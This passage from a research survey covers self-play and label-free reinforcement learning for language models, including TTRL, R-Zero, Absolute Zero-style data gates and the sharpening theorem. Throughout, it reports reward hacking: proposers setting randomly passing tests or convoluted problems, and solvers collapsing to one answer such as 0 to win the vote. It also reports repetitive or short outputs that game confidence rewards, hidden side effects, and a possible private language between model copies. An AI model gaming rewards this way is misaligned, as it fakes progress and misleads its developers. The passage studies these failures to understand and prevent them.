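A proposer can earn a high reward while the solver learns nothing. Wei and colleagues show this with a test that passes at random 26% of the time. The solver can't improve on that rate, so the proposer keeps earning close to its maximum. Requiring the same result on repeated runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because a test can calculate a seemingly random result from the text of the solver's code. Each repair then gets a consistent result unrelated to its quality.

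A proposer without that much freedom could stick to one narrow skill. For example, it could set long multiplication problems and add digits whenever the solver improved. The problems would stay at the right difficulty indefinitely without teaching the solver any other skill. Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical. They recommend basing tasks on varied real projects and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

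In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed a version of this problem in formal mathematics. They wanted their solver to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed problems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. For each unsolved problem, the proposer wrote a simpler related one for the solver to practise on, and received a higher reward if the new problem was hard but not impossible for the solver.

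After about 4 million attempted proofs, the proposer began to produce many more solvable problems, but they were of little use. More than 80% required proving that at least one of several statements was true, compared with under 10% of the original problems. The problems also became nearly ten times as long as the originals. Lean checked the proofs correctly throughout, so the proposer was reward hacking, not the solver.

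Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, played by a copy of the starting model. It scores each new problem for its relevance to the unsolved one and for how clear and simple it is. The proposer's reward becomes

difficulty reward × Guide score

so a problem of the right difficulty earns little if it is irrelevant or convoluted. With the Guide, the new problems stayed similar in length and form to the originals.

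The Guide had a smaller effect on the solver. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate the share of problems each method would eventually solve, which gave 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. That 1.6-point difference is only slightly above the 1.1 points below which they advise caution. Giving the proposer an unsolved problem to work from mattered more. When the proposer had neither a target problem nor the Guide, self-play did no better than reinforcement learning on the original problems alone.

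Training the proposer also helped, because an untrained one soon ran out of problems that challenged the solver. With the full method, a 7B model eventually solved more of the problems than a 671B model did with four attempts at each.

The Guide also depended on human judgment. During a long trial run, the researchers identified flaws in the generated problems and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise them. They also trained the Guide on 2,048 outputs from GPT-4.1 mini, mainly so that it would use the right format. The Guide then stayed fixed, so it might not detect a new kind of useless problem.

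The solver's training can also leave the proposer with nothing to learn from. When the solver was trained with CISPO, a standard algorithm, its answers became so uniform that it solved most problems either every time or never. Both outcomes give the proposer zero reward, and the combined system did no better than reinforcement learning without a proposer.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, use self-play to train two models from random weights. One model writes short programs, and the other learns to predict their output byte by byte. Rewarding programs only for difficulty failed because a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by adding random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues therefore reward a program if learning from its output would change the predictor's weights in a similar direction to its recent training. Random bytes earn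 little because they don't change the weights in a consistent direction.

The predictor steadily improved on text, images and audio that it had never trained on, and it improved faster than when it was trained on programs drawn at random. But the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used some real text and DNA data to choose the training settings. A model trained this way can learn general patterns such as repetition, but not facts about the world.

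### What running the code cannot check

A program can confirm that an agent reached a particular result, but not that the instruction asked for it. Absolute Zero doesn't check whether the description in an induction task is accurate. Liu and colleagues check that every app or object named in a task appeared in the proposer's attempt, but not that the instruction correctly describes the saved state. A solver could follow an inaccurate instruction perfectly and still fail.

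Checks can also miss side effects. For AppWorld, Explorer-Zero compares only the apps that the task mentions and that changed during the proposer's attempt. An agent that completed the task but also sent an unwanted payment through another app could still earn the full reward. Liu and colleagues note that their checks do not measure whether a task is safe or appropriate.

An interpreter also cannot provide knowledge that is in neither the model nor the environment. Wei and colleagues point out that a person who could interact only with Python might master the language but would never learn what real software projects contain. They also doubt that self-play alone can improve communication with people, because two copies of a model could develop an efficient private language that passes every test.

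## Majority voting as a substitute for correct answers

Absolute Zero can check an answer by running a program, but most questions can't be checked this way. One alternative is to have the model answer the same question many times and treat its most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. A reward for matching the pseudo-label is an intrinsic reward, because it depends only on the model's own outputs. The hope is that wrong attempts will give different answers, leaving the correct answer as the most common one.

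### How TTRL works

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the model write 64 solutions to each question. A program extracts the final answers and counts them. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and each solution that ends in it earns 1, while the others earn 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 solutions. When the question comes up again, the program counts the updated model's answers, so the pseudo-label can change.

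On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems, its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, almost as high as after training on the true answers to the same problems. Llama 3.1 8B improved less on AIME, from 4.6% to 10.0%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

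Some of the gain probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, a 1.5B model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those at medium difficulty, which suggests that it often failed to finish its solutions or present an answer properly. On the easiest problems, training cut its average response from 2,339 tokens to 624 and raised accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 points on the hardest problems.

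TTRL meets the definition of supervision-free training because it needs no human answers, although people wrote the questions. It does require final answers that a program can compare. Zuo and colleagues leave agent tasks to future work.

### How rewards can be right when the labels are wrong

At the start of the AIME run, the pseudo-label was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

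Suppose the right answer is 204. Two of ten attempts answer 113, one answers 204, and the other seven give seven different wrong answers. The vote picks 113, so the two attempts that gave it wrongly receive a reward and the correct attempt wrongly receives none. The other seven rightly receive none, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. The more scattered the wrong answers are, the more of the rewards are correct even when the vote is wrong. In the AIME run, the most common answer initially made up only 16.6% of all answers.

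The 92% overstates how much the model can learn from these rewards. When a model succeeds in 13% of its attempts, an evaluator that rejected everything would be right 87% of the time and would teach it nothing. GRPO also gives the most weight to the rare rewards. In the example, each attempt that answered 113 gets an advantage of +2.0, while every other attempt, including the correct one, gets −0.5. Lucky hits become rarer as the model's answers converge, and if all ten attempts answered 113, every reward would be wrong.

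### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what happens when this process repeats. They start from the usual training objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL penalty. The policy that maximises it has a known form:

new probability of a response = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under majority voting, the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for everything else. If p is the share of attempts that give the majority answer, one idealised update changes it to

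p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose p starts at 0.40 and β is 1. The first update gives 0.40 × 2.718 / (0.40 × 2.718 + 0.60) = 0.64. The table continues the calculation for two cases. In the second, the majority answer is wrong and 30% of attempts initially give the right one.

| | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward in both cases | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
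| Accuracy if the majority is right | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy if the majority is wrong | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The rewards are identical in the two cases, so nothing in the training record distinguishes them.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update raises its probability. Under these assumptions, that probability approaches 1, and each update eventually multiplies the remaining gap by e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 when β is 1. The final policy gives only the majority answer and keeps the relative probabilities of the different solutions that lead to it. He et al. call this sharpening because training amplifies the model's initial preference. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already derived a similar result for majority voting.

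That rate assumes the idealised update. A real update moves only part of the way, so training takes longer. The calculation also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy at each update. If the penalty were measured from the starting model instead, p would stop at 0.64. In practice that limit offers little protection, because developers often make the penalty's weight, β, very small.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in majority voting. A small sample can miss, by chance, the answer that the model gives most often, and a larger sample makes this less likely. The model's most common answer can also be wrong, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. This second error generally can't be detected without outside supervision.

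To see sharpening on individual problems, He and colleagues trained a 1.7B Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. They rewarded the model using a measure of its confidence instead of a vote. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. In the other three, it changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

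### Five rewards and three ways to fail

Majority voting is one of many intrinsic rewards. Others measure how confident the model is as it writes. He et al. compared five intrinsic rewards by training the same 1.7B model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In the formulas, T is the number of tokens in a response, yₜ is the token at position t, and πₜ is the probability distribution from which the model chose that token. H is entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out, and U is the distribution in which every token is equally likely.

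| Reward | Formula | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 for the most common answer, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U, πₜ) | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(πₜ) | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σ log πₜ(yₜ) | Repetitive text |
| Probability | The product of all πₜ(yₜ) | Very short responses |

The last two failures follow from the formulas. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response about 0.00003, so the probability reward favours short responses. The entropy rewards are averaged over tokens, so the model can raise them by adding predictable text, such as by repeating a phrase it has just written.

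A model trained with majority voting at first matched or beat one trained on true answers. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on separate tests fell. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per question, but accuracy eventually declined under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

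Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had found the same rise and fall with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the model by majority voting on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. On two of the sets, its best score roughly matched the score from training with true answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, its score peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final score with true answers, and then fell sharply. The reward jumped at the same time. By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

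The majority answer is sometimes 0. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3B Qwen model trained on science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same behaviour in mathematics.

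The sharpening theorem doesn't fully explain this kind of collapse. If the majority answer to each question never changed, a model would end up about as accurate as its first majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single attempt. The sucrose model can hardly have started with 0 as its most common answer to every question. It learned to give one answer that wins every vote, which breaks the theorem's first assumption. Shafayat and colleagues give the simpler explanation that the reward depends only on agreement, and a model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself perfectly.

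### Why the model can beat its own first vote

Sharpening also can't explain all of the early success. Before TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 66.4% of MATH-500 right by majority vote over 64 attempts. After TTRL, a single attempt was right 83.4% of the time, so the model must have learned something from some questions that helped it answer others.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by the way each update adds together the changes from a whole batch of questions. In the paper's measurements, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong pseudo-label therefore does little harm by itself, but wrong labels matter if many of them push the model in the same direction.

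If the updates from B questions each have size 1 and point in the same direction, their sum has size B. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the sum has size of only about √B. For a batch of 256 questions, the two sums are 256 and about 16. Wilson and colleagues found that the updates from true answers partly share a direction, while the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated as random noise. In the first batch for a 4B Qwen model, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update was still expected to improve the model's true reward on 82% of them.

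They then introduced errors into the true rewards. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the average direction of the update unchanged. Reversing the same share based on response length reduced the update's similarity to the correct direction from 1 to 0.29, and at 31% the update pointed away from it. The kind of error also mattered more than its rate in the earlier arithmetic experiments. A habit of answering 0 is an extreme case of a shared error, since it produces the same mistake on every question.

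The explanation fits the early phase better than the later one. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for 20 updates, and did not analyse the instability that began after the 15th. Even within those 20 updates, the model improved more when trained with true answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 when voting over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with true answers. Its single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 with true answers, a much smaller gap. Majority-vote training mainly helped the model reach in one attempt answers it could already reach by voting.

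### Small sets of questions

Models trained on only a few problems often don't collapse. He and colleagues trained the 1.7B model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 updates each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the reward. When they repeated the smaller runs with different random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

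They suggest that the model memorises a small set without changing its general behaviour. When trained on 32 problems, the model reached a KL distance of only 0.057 from the starting model, about half the distance with 512 problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest instead that learning stops once all the attempts at each question agree, because every advantage is then zero. This happens soon with a small set. A large set continues to include questions on which the attempts differ, so the model has more to gain from finding one answer it can give to every question. The two explanations are compatible, and neither experiment distinguishes between them.

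This helps explain why TTRL can work on a benchmark of 30 problems even though the same reward fails on 17,000. The number of passes probably matters too. Zuo and colleagues trained on the 500 problems of MATH-500 for only ten passes, whereas 600 updates on 512 problems amount to more than 37 passes.

In a harsher test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the first vote was wrong. After 100 updates, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet the model's scores on two other sets of problems improved. They also trained the model separately on six problems where the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, and it learned to solve two problems it hadn't practised. Those were the same two it had corrected when trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

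The model might have learned to finish its solutions or to commit to one approach, which would help on any problem, so its improvement doesn't show that wrong labels teach mathematics. Wilson and colleagues also point out that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

### Attempts to delay the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, with their true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was also close to its best at that point. This method needs fewer than 200 true answers, but it makes the decision to stop depend on human labels.

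They also tried two remedies that need no true answers. In the first, the untrained model's majority answer to each problem served as a fixed pseudo-label, so a model that answered 0 to everything would get almost no reward. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as with the original method at its best. In the second, they trained only on the one-third of the DAPO problems where the untrained model's answers were most consistent. This delayed the collapse considerably, and the model did about as well as one trained with true answers on the full set.

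Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but provided a much weaker training signal toward correct answers. Developers who use fixed labels for stability may have to accept slower progress.

*Co-rewarding* takes the pseudo-label for a question from the model's answers to a rephrased version, and the pseudo-label for the rephrased version from its answers to the original. Training stayed stable on two sets of problems where ordinary majority voting collapsed. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if the agreement is strong, and uses the vote to identify answers that are probably wrong. But most variants still judge an answer by how often the model gives it, as *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes, so they remain vulnerable to mistakes the model makes consistently.

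He and colleagues trained seven models with majority voting and recorded when each one collapsed, meaning that fewer than 1% of its rewards were correct. The models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. The test could therefore help developers choose a starting model, since it processed 5.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary training. Measuring how many rewards are correct requires true answers, although the researchers say that the test needs none.

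### Checks from outside the model

He and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards can't scale indefinitely, and recommend rewards that depend on something outside the model. Training can reward a model for predicting what comes next in existing text, or for solving any task where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Unlike a majority vote, these checks don't change as the model changes.

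Their own experiment is a less clear example. It used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it was correct. Rewarding the model based on these judgments worked much better than rewarding confidence. Around the 200th update, the model began to exploit its own judgments and the rewards became less accurate. Their accuracy later recovered and stayed above 50%, while the model's true success rate kept rising.

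In this experiment, the model was still the judge, although arithmetic gave it something definite to check. A starting model without instruction training succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, while an instruction-trained version succeeded with both. The experiment supports the idea that checking can be easier than solving, but it doesn't test a judge independent of the model.

### R-Zero: questions that split the vote

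TTRL needs a supply of questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had a model write those too. Two copies of the same starting model become a proposer, called the Challenger, and a solver. The solver answers each new question ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger earns an uncertainty reward of

1 − 2·|p − 0.5|

The reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 when three or seven agree, and 0 when all ten do. To discourage repetition, the system groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for each question in it. If five answers to a question agree but its group makes up a quarter of the batch, the question therefore earns 0.75.

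After this training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The data gate keeps questions on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver then trains on them with GRPO, using its majority answers as pseudo-labels, and the two models repeat the cycle.

The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 48.6 |
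| R-Zero with an untrained Challenger | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.7 |
| R-Zero | 49.9 | 53.7 |

R-Zero did better than Absolute Zero, although it had no interpreter to check the answers. R-Zero was trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two kinds of reward. R-Zero's results still show that majority voting can support a proposer-solver loop for a few rounds. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the 4B model's mathematics score by 3.3 points, and removing the gate lowered it by 1.7.

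The uncertainty reward resembles Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, but it measures how often the solver's answers agree, not how often they are correct. A question can split the vote because it is hard, because its wording is ambiguous, or because it has no answer. An ambiguous or unanswerable question could keep splitting the vote however much the solver improved, much like the randomly passing test that Wei and colleagues described for coding agents. Huang and colleagues argue that the gate removes many such questions, because their answers often scatter so widely that fewer than three agree. The gate can't remove such a question if it produces two popular answers.

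*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about images, argues that the reward measures only how confused the solver is, not whether a question would teach the solver to use its tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the proposer when several solvers disagree. That adds information only if the solvers make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading models acting as judges, in which the models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

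R-Zero's two rewards also conflict in a more basic way. The Challenger earns the most reward for questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions. According to VentureBeat, the share of majority-vote labels that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. These figures are approximate because the researchers judged correctness against a stronger language model's answers.

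In Huang and colleagues' tests of R-Zero, performance eventually fell at every model size. The 0.6B model peaked after the first round, while the 4B model improved for three rounds before declining. Less accurate labels are a likely cause, though a narrowing range of questions could have the same effect. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives a small set of human-labelled examples to both the model that writes the questions and the model that answers them, which raised the 8B model's mathematics score 3 points above R-Zero's.

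## An experiment on which self-generated tasks to admit

R-Zero's scores fell after a few rounds, but it's hard to tell whether bad questions or bad rewards caused the decline. To separate these causes, Pu, Weng and colleagues (*Survive or Collapse*, 2026) trained a 4B Qwen model by self-play, varied the rewards for the proposer and the solver, and switched the data gate on and off.

### Two rewards and a gate

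The task is the deduction question from Absolute Zero, in which the model is given a Python program and an input and must predict the output. Training starts from a pool of 32 programs and uses GRPO, with eight tasks per update and 16 attempts at each.

The solver's reward can be grounded, meaning that each attempt is compared with the Python interpreter's output, or intrinsic, meaning that attempts are rewarded for agreeing with each other, whether or not they are right. The proposer's reward can likewise use the interpreter's answers or only the solver's answers.

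As in Absolute Zero, the gate admits a program only if it runs without error and gives the same output on two runs. If both rewards are intrinsic and the gate is on, the interpreter influences which programs the model trains on but never grades an answer.

The researchers ran seven of the eight combinations. Before training, the model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly on separate programs of the same kind. The table shows its accuracy late in training.

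| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | 67–71% | Below 1% |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | 67–71% | 0.2% |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Not run | Below 1% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 67% | 0.7% |

With the gate on, a solver trained without feedback on whether its answers were right did about as well as one graded by the interpreter. Training collapsed without the gate under every combination of rewards, even when the interpreter supplied both.

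### Programs with no right answer

A program that uses the clock or a random number has no single correct output. If it gets into training, the solver receives a grounded reward for matching whatever the program happened to return, so careful reasoning is rewarded no more than guessing.

An intrinsic reward fails differently, because ambiguous tasks can earn the highest reward for agreement. On an ordinary program, ten of 16 attempts might give the right output while the other six make different mistakes, so agreement is far from complete. If the program has no fixed output, there is nothing to work out, and the easiest way for all 16 attempts to agree is to give a stock answer such as "None". The model can then start giving stock answers to ordinary programs too, much as models trained by majority voting learned to answer 0 to almost everything.

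To separate these two causes, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language with 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and "if". Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. The gate rejects expressions that fail on any of 25 test inputs, for example by dividing by zero.

The model started at about 53% on a test of 150 harder expressions. With the gate, it reached about 60%. Without the gate, models with a grounded solver reward stayed near 53%, while those with an intrinsic solver reward got worse, falling to 18% when both rewards were intrinsic. Removing ambiguity therefore prevented the collapse under grounded rewards but not under agreement rewards. The gain is only about ten expressions and could partly be chance, but the fall to 18% is much too large to be explained by chance.

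### Why a better-informed proposer made things worse

When the solver's reward was intrinsic and the gate was off, the model collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward was grounded than if it was intrinsic. Accuracy ended near zero in both cases. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox".

Their explanation is that a proposer that can see the interpreter's answers writes cleaner, better-defined programs. The solver's attempts then converge faster, but its reward does not push them toward the correct answer. The same two rewards worked well with the gate on.

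The evidence for the difference in speed is a comparison of two runs, which doesn't directly test the explanation. Clean tasks speed up the failure here, which is in some tension with the account of ambiguous programs. Both could be true if the model learns a stock answer on ambiguous programs and then applies it more easily to clean ones, but the results don't show this.

### How much can the gate leak?

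Pu and colleagues then let each invalid program through with probability ε, the leak rate, while still admitting every valid one. Both rewards were intrinsic. They tracked the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks:

gap = average agreement reward − share of answers the interpreter finds correct

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate programs fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 20%, but it dropped to 0.4% at 40%.

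The collapse was hard to see in a broader score that also included easier problems and other kinds of task. At the 40% leak rate this score was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, and it fell below that value only at a leak rate of 70%. With a strict gate it reached 61.9%, so almost all the improvement was lost at the 40% leak rate. A developer with only one training run could compare it only with the untrained model, and might not notice the loss.

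The gap gives an earlier warning, but measuring it requires correct answers. In this experiment the interpreter could supply them, but developers who use agreement as the reward often do so because they have no such source.

The leak rate also isn't the share of bad tasks in training. If a share v of the proposer's programs is valid, the share of invalid programs among those admitted is

(1 − v)·ε / (v + (1 − v)·ε)

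If half the programs are valid, a 5% leak means about 5% of the admitted programs are invalid, and a 40% leak means 29% are. If only a tenth are valid, those shares rise to 31% and 78%. The thresholds in this experiment may therefore not apply to another proposer, or even to the same one later in training.

That may be one reason the collapse came so early. The gate's Youden's J is 1 − ε, which is still 0.6 at the 40% leak rate. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts decline only when J is below zero, but it covers grading errors on a fixed set of tasks. In self-play, bad tasks can also change what the proposer writes next.

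### Relaxing the gate later

Pu and colleagues tested whether a leak does less harm once the model has learned the basics. They trained a model with a strict gate for 150 updates and then allowed a 5% leak. The model kept pace with one trained under a strict gate throughout until the 400th update, then fell behind. Its accuracy was 42.0% at the 450th update, compared with 67.4% for the other model, and 48.1% at the 500th, compared with 68.6%.

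They conclude that even a stable model needs a strict gate. But a 5% leak from the beginning had lowered performance by less than one percentage point, and it's not clear why one that starts later would do more damage. The difference may come from variation between runs, so the exact thresholds are less certain than the overall pattern.

### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that the stability of self-play depends on the gate rather than the reward. The evidence within their experiment is strong, because the gate changed results by more than 60 points, while the choice of reward changed them by only a few points when the gate was on.

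But the gate is also an outside check, because the interpreter ran every new program even with two intrinsic rewards. The experiment therefore compares two places to use an interpreter, and gives no evidence that a model could do without one.

The runs were also short, at no more than 700 updates. With eight tasks per update, the solver worked through at most 5,600 tasks, counting repeats. In a study by He and colleagues, the most stable majority-voting setup collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through 17,000 problems, which is about 12 times as much practice. Those problems came from an existing collection with known answers, so a filter for valid tasks would probably have removed few of them. Training collapsed anyway, so a longer run by Pu and colleagues might have collapsed too.

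The strict gate may also have helped by keeping the pool of tasks small. In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained on small sets of problems usually stayed stable. Pu and colleagues didn't test whether a much larger pool of equally valid programs would remain safe.

### Rewards for valid tasks

Once a gate has removed invalid tasks, the proposer's reward still affects how useful the remaining ones are. *CompassPlay* (2026) kept Absolute Zero's execution check but replaced its difficulty reward with

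reward = cos(g, g_ref)

where g is the gradient for learning the new task's verified solution and g_ref is the average gradient for learning the solutions to 32 reference mathematics problems. The reward is high if practising the task would change the solver's weights in a similar direction to learning the reference solutions.

Averaged over three runs, training with this reward gave scores of 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% with the difficulty reward. The mathematics gain is uncertain because the new method's scores varied between runs by about as much as the gain. The reference solutions act as labels from outside the model, so this version still uses supervision.

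A variant for Lean used no outside solutions. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof served as the reference. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible new problems were near-copies of the theorems in the prompts, often with only the names changed. With a difficulty reward, that share fell below 1%. The copies were valid, and Lean could check their proofs, but they taught little new. Multiplying the reward by a measure of each problem's difference from the original suppressed the copying.

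### Mistakes that a gate can catch

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) used the same 4B starting model to study which mistakes self-play corrects. One natural mistake was that the model usually rounded 54.5 to 55, whereas Python rounds it to 54 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number.

The model wrote programs, stated their outputs, and then trained on its solutions that matched an answer key. The table shows how often it made the rounding mistake after three rounds in each of two runs.

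| Answer key | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 62% |
| The model's stated output, unchecked | 67% | 42% |
| The stated output, only if execution agrees | 16% | 19% |
| The output from execution | 4% | 4% |
| Execution, but no tasks that expose the mistake | 37% | 56% |

Filtering the model's own answers achieved most of the correction, which supports using gates, but taking the answers from execution worked better. The gate was also wasteful. In the first run, it initially rejected 63% of the tasks that exposed this mistake or a similar one about division, but it also rejected 43% of all other tasks because the model often mispredicted what its own programs would do.

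### Mistakes that execution confirms

Chauhan and colleagues also trained the model to read "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote tasks consisting of a short description and a program, and the solver saw only the description. All 1,302 programs they checked contained the misreading, so running them always produced a wrong answer key. After three rounds, the model answered correctly in at most 3% of attempts.

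The gate in *Survive or Collapse* would not catch this kind of error. The programs don't do what the description asks, but they run normally and give the same output twice.

A copy of the model without the misreading could write better answer keys. When this copy wrote a new program from each description, the trained model's accuracy rose to between 23% and 58% across four runs. This is a favourable test because the researchers knew which model was free of the mistake, and a developer usually wouldn't know that.

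The correction also introduced a new mistake. After six rounds in one run, the model was right 88% of the time on lists that contained the limit, but on lists without it, the share of answers that were too high had risen from 7% to 46%. The model had learned to often count the next number above the limit as well, for example counting 17 as "at most 16". Nearly all its training tasks had included the limit in the list, so they rarely exposed this mistake.

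### Running out of new tasks

A strict gate keeps training stable but can leave few new tasks to train on. Late in Pu and colleagues' run, only about 0.7% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. Their settings imply 128 proposals per update, so the pool gained about one new task each time. The solver practised on eight tasks per update, so most of them were older.

In the run with two grounded rewards, learning was fast for the first 160 updates, slowed until about the 440th as the model relied on old tasks, and then stopped. Loosening the gate didn't help. The share of usable tasks stayed flat up to a 20% leak rate and rose only after the model had begun to collapse. Pu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck was finding tasks of suitable difficulty, not valid ones.

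In Explorer-Zero, by contrast, Liu, Belli and colleagues found that the share of tasks passing the gate rose from about 45% to 80%. Their gate checks a task's form and whether its subtasks are redundant, but not its difficulty. The acceptance rates in the two studies therefore measure different things, and a high rate doesn't show that the agent can still learn from the tasks.

A difficulty filter can also reject the tasks a model needs most. Chauhan and colleagues had taught the model with the "at most" misreading to count from zero as well, so it read "the third smallest" as the fourth smallest. They kept only tasks that the solver got right in one to seven of eight attempts. In the first round, the unaffected model's answer key was correct on 395 of 428 tasks about this mistake, but only one task passed the filter because the solver almost never answered correctly. After six rounds, the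 solver still made the mistake 96% of the time.

The proposer also wrote fewer useful tasks as training went on. In one run, tasks that exposed the rounding mistake fell from 60 to 20 per round by the third round, and those that exposed the division mistake fell from 128 to 24. Asking for missing cases didn't always help either. When prompted for lists that left out the limit, the model with the "at most" misreading produced none in 2,061 tasks. It often added a sentence to the description, such as one assuming the limit was absent, but included the limit anyway.

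Problems from outside the loop can guide which tasks the proposer writes. Bailey and colleagues had the proposer write easier versions of unsolved Lean problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to solve 1,346 of the original problems in about 4 million attempts. With self-play, the solver proved almost 10% of these, but it used 8 million attempts. The solver made steady progress on them from early in self-play training, so the extra attempts probably don't explain the whole difference.

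### Measuring what is left to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play can continue to improve a model only if each round's data contains more structure that the model can learn. They estimate this quantity, called epiplexity, by training a model on the data and adding up, over all its tokens,

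loss when the model first sees the token − loss after training

The loss is high when a token is hard for the model to predict. Random digits stay hard to predict and a trivial program is easy from the start, so both contribute little to the total. The total is largest for data that is unfamiliar at first but follows rules the model can learn.

The researchers ran Absolute Zero's method on a 3B Qwen model for nine rounds. On abduction tasks, where the solver must find an input that produces a given output, its average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94. Meanwhile, the epiplexity of these tasks rose from 49,000 bits to 183,000 in the eighth round, then fell back to 49,000 in the ninth. The epiplexity of induction tasks jumped repeatedly between about 76,000 and 460,000 bits. The solver's reward therefore gave little indication of how much it could learn from the new tasks.

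The measurements may be unstable. Most values for each kind of task cluster around two levels, with sudden jumps between them. The method trains for several passes and reports the value from the pass with the best overall compression, so a small change in the data could change which pass it selects. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure isn't yet widely validated and can't replace tests of accuracy. They recommend improving the proposer and grader along with the solver, giving the model more capacity as it learns, and having it seek new information from outside. They didn't test whether these changes would keep self-play going.

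Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, turned a related idea into a rule for stopping. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure

gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round

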